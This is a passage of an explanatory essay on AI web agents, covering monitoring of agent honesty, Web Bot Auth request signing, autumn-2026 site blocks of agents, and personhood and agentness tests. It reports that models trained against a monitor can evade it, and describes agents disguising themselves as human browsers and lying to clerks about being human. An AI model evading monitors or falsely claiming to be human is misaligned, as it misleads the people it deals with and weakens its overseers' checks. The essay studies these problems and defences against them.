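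*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much access to the weights helps a monitor. The researchers trained the model they wanted to check to play a second role, an "observer", which uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about what the assistant has done. They compared the observer with other methods on five tests, including ones for flattery, lies under pressure, reward hacking and false claims to be human. A score of 1 means a method always ranks the bad transcripts as more suspicious than the good ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

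| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer that shares the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| Asking the assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Tool that turns internal activity into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer's lead over the outside reader was useful but not enormous, and the outside reader still had the whole transcript, which is far more than a website gets. On the test that included false claims to be human, the observer did no better than the best of the other methods, perhaps because such a claim is easy to see in a transcript. The comparison with the two outside models trained on the observer's data may also overstate the value of shared weights. Those models did worse than an outside model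 without that training, so the data may have suited them badly.

Not everyone who runs an agent has this access. A company that builds a booking agent on a rented model can read the agent's logs but usually can't inspect the model's weights, while the model's developer may never see the websites the agent visits. If the agent starts telling hotel clerks that it is human, the evidence could be split between the two companies.

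Access to the model also lets a developer train it directly against a monitor, which can make that monitor useless. A website can't do this alone, because its refusals change an agent's weights only if somebody trains on them. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping additional monitors out of training to check whether the model has adapted. Evasion also weakened the judges that Wong and colleagues had kept out of training, so the reserve monitors should probably work differently from the training monitor. For example, if the training monitor reads text, a reserve monitor could read the model's internal activity.

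## Signed identity for agents

If sites served agents that identified themselves truthfully, developers would have less reason to disguise their agents. But a site can't safely rely on the name in a user-agent string, because anybody can fake it. Web Bot Auth, the main attempt to solve this problem, adds a cryptographic signature to each request so that the site can check who sent it.

### From key to decision

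Web Bot Auth builds on RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024 for signing web requests. The company that runs the agent creates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a file on its website. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone who has the private key can make one.

When the agent requests a page, its software signs a short text containing the site's name, the current time, and the signature's expiry time. The request carries the signature, a list of the parts it covers, an identifier for the key and, usually, the location of the operator's public keys. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that protects it, looks up the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own policy to that operator and may serve the page, charge for it, slow the agent down or refuse the request.

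Signing the site's name and an expiry time makes a stolen signature less useful. A dishonest shop that receives a signed request can't reuse it at a bank, because the signature is tied to the shop's name. A signature also works from any network address, so an agent on a customer's laptop could use one. But a private key copied onto millions of laptops wouldn't stay private. The company would have to sign each request on its own servers, or give every copy of the software a separate key that it could cancel.

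A valid signature shows only that someone with the operator's private key signed the request. Browserbase, the cloud-browser company that Perplexity named as the source of the disguised requests in Cloudflare's test, has adopted the scheme. It writes that signing will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, which no signature can do. Its comparison of the signature to a passport is more accurate, since a passport identifies its holder without predicting their behavior.

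A signature also doesn't show that the user agreed to what the agent is doing. An agent using a stolen password could sign every request correctly. Xu and Li (2026) add in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a simple script can use an authenticated agent's identity, so the site can't be sure that a language model is involved. The model can still lie to a hotel clerk in a chat window, because the surrounding software does the signing and the clerk never sees the signature.

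*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth as a draft protocol. OpenAI and Google already sign some of their agents' requests, and Google's reCAPTCHA uses signatures to recognise agents before it scores their behaviour. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth to let merchants link a registered agent to a customer and control its payments, which addresses part of the consent problem.

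None of these companies seems to have published what share of agent traffic is signed. The closest figure comes from the AI Agent Index, which found that one of 30 agents signed its traffic at the end of 2025.

### When signing pays

Let a_s be the share of visits that sites serve to a signed agent. Signing costs almost nothing per visit, so in the terms of the earlier inequality, it beats disguise when

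a_s·v > a_d·v − c − q·L

In the earlier example, sites served every disguised visit, a served visit was worth 50 cents, and disguise cost 7 cents a visit, including the risk of being caught. Under those assumptions, signing is more profitable than disguise if sites serve more than 86% of signed visits. The result for Anthropic's genuine fetcher suggests that a well-known company could get about 96% of its signed visits served, if sites trust its signature as much as its published addresses.

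A signed identity is only informative if false claims are difficult or impossible to make. Web Bot Auth makes it nearly impossible to impersonate another signed agent, because a scraper can't sign as ChatGPT Agent without OpenAI's private key. But the scraper can still create a key under a new name, or leave its requests unsigned and try to pass as a person.

Bots can easily take new names, so the penalty for misbehaving has to be the loss of an established one. Cloudflare now calls a bot "Verified" if it identifies itself honestly and doesn't abuse the trust it has earned, according to Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*. A bot that breaks either condition loses the label, as Perplexity's crawlers did in 2025.

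That threat deters large operators more than small ones. Suppose signing is worth 5 cents more per visit than disguise, the gap between the 2 cents and 7 cents in the earlier example. An operator with 100,000 visits a month then gains $60,000 a year by signing. If Cloudflare catches abuse one time in ten and withdraws the label for a year, the operator's expected loss from abuse is $6,000, so abuse that earns less than this doesn't pay. For a developer with 1,000 visits a month, the expected loss is $60. A site therefore has some reason to trust a large operator's signature more, even if the small developer is just as honest.

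Passing as a person is harder to deter, because people don't sign their requests either. A missing signature would be suspicious if every legitimate visitor signed. As it is, an unsigned request that identifies its browser as Chrome could come from a person or a hidden agent.

Signing therefore still depends on bot detection to make it hard for agents to hide. Cloudflare's Precursor tracks how visitors move the cursor and behave throughout a visit, instead of checking them once at the start. Lee and Elmore say that this makes it harder to imitate a person over several pages. They report 206 million Precursor checks in one day, on more than 73,000 domains, but not how many bots the checks caught or how many people they wrongly flagged.

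Lee and Elmore also worry about what bot makers learn from a plain refusal, which they call the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". Cloudflare planned to let sites answer suspected bots at random towards the end of 2026, or send unauthorised ones into an endless maze of AI-generated pages. A third option is to feed them fake prices or stock levels. A site that does this deceives the bot's operator, and an honest agent that the site misclassifies will pass the false price on to its user. This gives agents a reason to sign their requests on sites that welcome them and to disguise themselves better on sites that don't.

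### The refusals of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 several large companies refused access to agents. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and make bookings. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, seemed to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them.

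Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon couldn't have named Muse in robots.txt because Muse had no user-agent name. Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Amazon could no longer count on anti-hacking law.

Amazon could fairly complain that Muse didn't identify itself, but it wouldn't have let Muse in even if it had. Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, reports that Amazon allows no outside agents in its store, although it develops its own. Amazon's spokesperson said that agents should "operate openly" and respect a company's choice not to take part. If Muse had signed its requests, Amazon could have refused the first one without needing to detect that it came from an agent.

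Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes an article in The Verge, lists several more refusals. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026) adds some of the companies' explanations. The last column of the table is inferred from those explanations.

| Company | What happened | Reason given | Would a signature have helped? |
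|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocked Muse | Undeclared access, stored login details | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | Tries to stop agents that use customers' passwords | Security | Not by itself |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents from customers' accounts | Security | Not by itself |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data | Licensing | Only with a licence |
| Delta | Has no booking route for outside agents | No integration | No |
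| Walmart | Its checks interrupted Muse | Not aimed at Muse | Probably |

The banks have the strongest case. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents log in with customers' passwords and read the screen to move money, which he called unsafe. He warned that customers who share their passwords may be liable for what the agent does. The bank could use a signature to identify the company that runs the agent, but it also has to know whether the customer approved the transfer.

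Walmart's test for confirming that visitors are human seems to have obstructed Muse by accident. Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners and said it hadn't built the test to stop Muse. It is less clear whether Delta blocks agents on purpose. The Verge wrote that Delta was preventing agents from booking tickets, while InternetUA says only that the airline has no integration for them and didn't confirm blocking any deliberately. Users have also reported losing access to Cars.com and Amtrak, but the reasons are unconfirmed. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) likewise distinguishes deliberate blocks from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper.

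Signing helps agents get into sites that would otherwise block them by accident, but it also makes them easier to block deliberately. Suppose an unsigned agent visits Walmart and Amazon equally often and gets into each on 60% of its visits. If signing raises that to 100% at Walmart and lowers it to zero at Amazon, the agent's average falls from 60% to 50%. Its developer would do best to have it sign at Walmart and hide its identity at Amazon.

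To remove that option, somebody has to connect the agent's behaviour at the two stores. Cloudflare can do this for sites on its network by withdrawing the "Verified" label from an operator that hides at any of them. The evolved robots became honest when they shared the consequences of one another's signals, and withdrawing the label everywhere would have a similar effect on all of an operator's agents. But an operator that wants to keep its label would also have to give up on every site that refuses agents, even when the refusal is unreasonable.

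Sites could still decide that refusing agents costs them too much. Ginzburg, who runs an AI company, argues in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend a competitor* (2026) that agents stop sending customers to sites that refuse them. Kitson thinks Amazon will hardly notice, because few people buy things through agents yet. Smaller shops may have more to gain from admitting agents. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of online stores to agents.

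### Who decides which agents to trust

Cloudflare can punish a hidden agent across many sites, and that power could also make it a gatekeeper. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* approves of signatures but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To get onto Cloudflare's trusted lists, an operator has to apply, meet its policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes an agent when its traffic stops and restores it when the traffic returns. Agent Community calls this both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

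A bot can use Web Bot Auth to identify itself to any site without Cloudflare's permission, and the site can check the public key without Cloudflare's help, as Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* stresses. But many sites let the company that protects them decide which bots to admit, and sites behind Cloudflare and Akamai accounted for most of the refusals measured in October 2026. In August, Cloudflare also announced a wallet that will let agents make payments and give them a verifiable identity. Cloudflare (2026) presents it as a tool for buying content and services. The company would then be selling agents some of the means to get into sites while also selling sites the means to refuse them.

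A shared standard could limit this power, because agents and sites could switch providers without losing their credentials. In November Cloudflare announced a coalition for Trusted Agent Delegation, which will take its work to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many internet standards. However, Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the members, so it's hard to tell whether any of them represent small developers.

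Small developers can make a key for free, but they can't easily get others to recognise it. Someone whose agent books one table a week will never reach a volume threshold. Cloudflare has a reason to set one, because an operator with little traffic has little to lose by cheating, but it also excludes honest newcomers. A refundable deposit, which the developer would forfeit for abuse, could in principle replace a long record.

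Anyone could copy a private key included in an open-source agent's code, so each person who runs the agent needs a separate key and somewhere to publish the public half. Lacking verified status may matter less for these agents than it seems, though, since most popular sites in the October measurements served the unfamiliar research bot even though it sent no signature.

A small developer can also run an agent through a company such as Browserbase, which signs requests for its customers. The customers then share one reputation, so a site that blocks the company because of one abuser also blocks everyone else. Cloudflare's remedy is a Hashed User ID, a code that distinguishes one user of an agent from another, so that a site can act against one user and keep serving the rest.

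Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) defends this kind of control by arguing that users and sites should keep their responsibilities to each other when an agent comes between them. The company also expects that blocking all agents will become impractical once they make up most of the traffic, though it gives no date for that. The new controls presented in Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) let site owners refuse agents more selectively, for example by blocking some agents only from pages that carry ads. A partial refusal is better for a developer than a complete one, so these tools could make signing more attractive if sites use them in place of general bans.

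*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that sites publish a file, agent-permissions.json, listing what agents may do there. This needs no intermediary. The paper predicts that many agents will comply if they have the chance, as big search crawlers do with robots.txt, and sites could then concentrate their detection on those that don't. But complying was easy for search engines because sites wanted them to visit. A shopping agent gains nothing by complying with a file that bans all agents.

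### Proving that there is a person

Personhood credentials let people prove that they are human. Typically, an issuer checks once that somebody is a real person, then gives them a token that other sites can verify without learning their name. If people had such credentials, a visitor with neither a credential nor an agent's signature would look suspicious.

*Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare is working with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft on a related system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Many sites already know their customers from logins or past purchases. Under PACT, such a site can vouch for a customer by issuing an anonymous token, which the customer's agent can present to other sites.

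A PACT token therefore shows that a person is behind the visit, but not who is operating the browser. This fits "I am not a robot" if "I" means the user. The token is enough for a ticket seller that wants a real buyer for each order, and the agent has no reason to fake mouse movements. It is less useful to a newspaper that sells advertising, because it doesn't show whether anyone will see the ads.

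People could sell their tokens, as some already sell CAPTCHA answers and the use of their home connections. The defence is to limit how many tokens each person gets. If each person gets one token per concert and each token allows two tickets, a tout who wants 500 tickets has to obtain tokens from 250 people. Such limits would do little against a scraper that needs only a few tokens to read a whole site. Issuers that rely on purchase history could also exclude people who have none, as reCAPTCHA v3 may.

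### Proving that there is an AI

Some services instead want to admit AI agents while keeping out simple scripts that could flood them with junk. Xu and Li use the term "Proof-of-Agentness" for evidence that a language model is taking part. Their test generates a story of roughly 600 to 1,100 words from a template, fills it with random facts, and asks a question about them. The server already has the facts, so it can work out the answer without a language model.

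Eight inexpensive models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, typically in one to six seconds. Of two scripts that matched words and patterns, one got 21% right and the other 4%. The better script takes about three milliseconds per attempt and would need about five attempts on average, so it would get in almost immediately if a site allowed unlimited tries. Xu and Li suggest removing the questions that simple programs can solve, and a site could also limit attempts.

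Even then, a spammer can pay for a language model to answer. Each test uses 1,647 tokens on average. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, a thousand tests cost about 82 cents, close to the dollar that a thousand CAPTCHA answers cost in 2010. The spammer can also use the model once, to pass the test, and run a script afterwards. Like a CAPTCHA, the test only adds a cost to each admission, and its value depends on how much the spammer can do before the site requires another test.

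*ACAPTCHA* describes a stricter version for services meant only for agents, such as Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and vote. Agents must complete a series of linked tasks within a time limit too short for people. Xu and colleagues criticise several earlier "reverse CAPTCHAs" because they require calculations that a ten-line script can do.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour alone. They recorded 720 visits to a mock shop by 12 people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent. Some of the scripts posed as agents by using the same browser tools. Four classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average. The best made no mistakes in 600 test visits, but only 24 of those were by people. Two of the others mistook about one in eight script visits for agent visits.

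An agent gains nothing by posing as a person on a service that welcomes AI, so these tests remove one motive for disguise. But they also give people who run scripts a reason to disguise them as agents.
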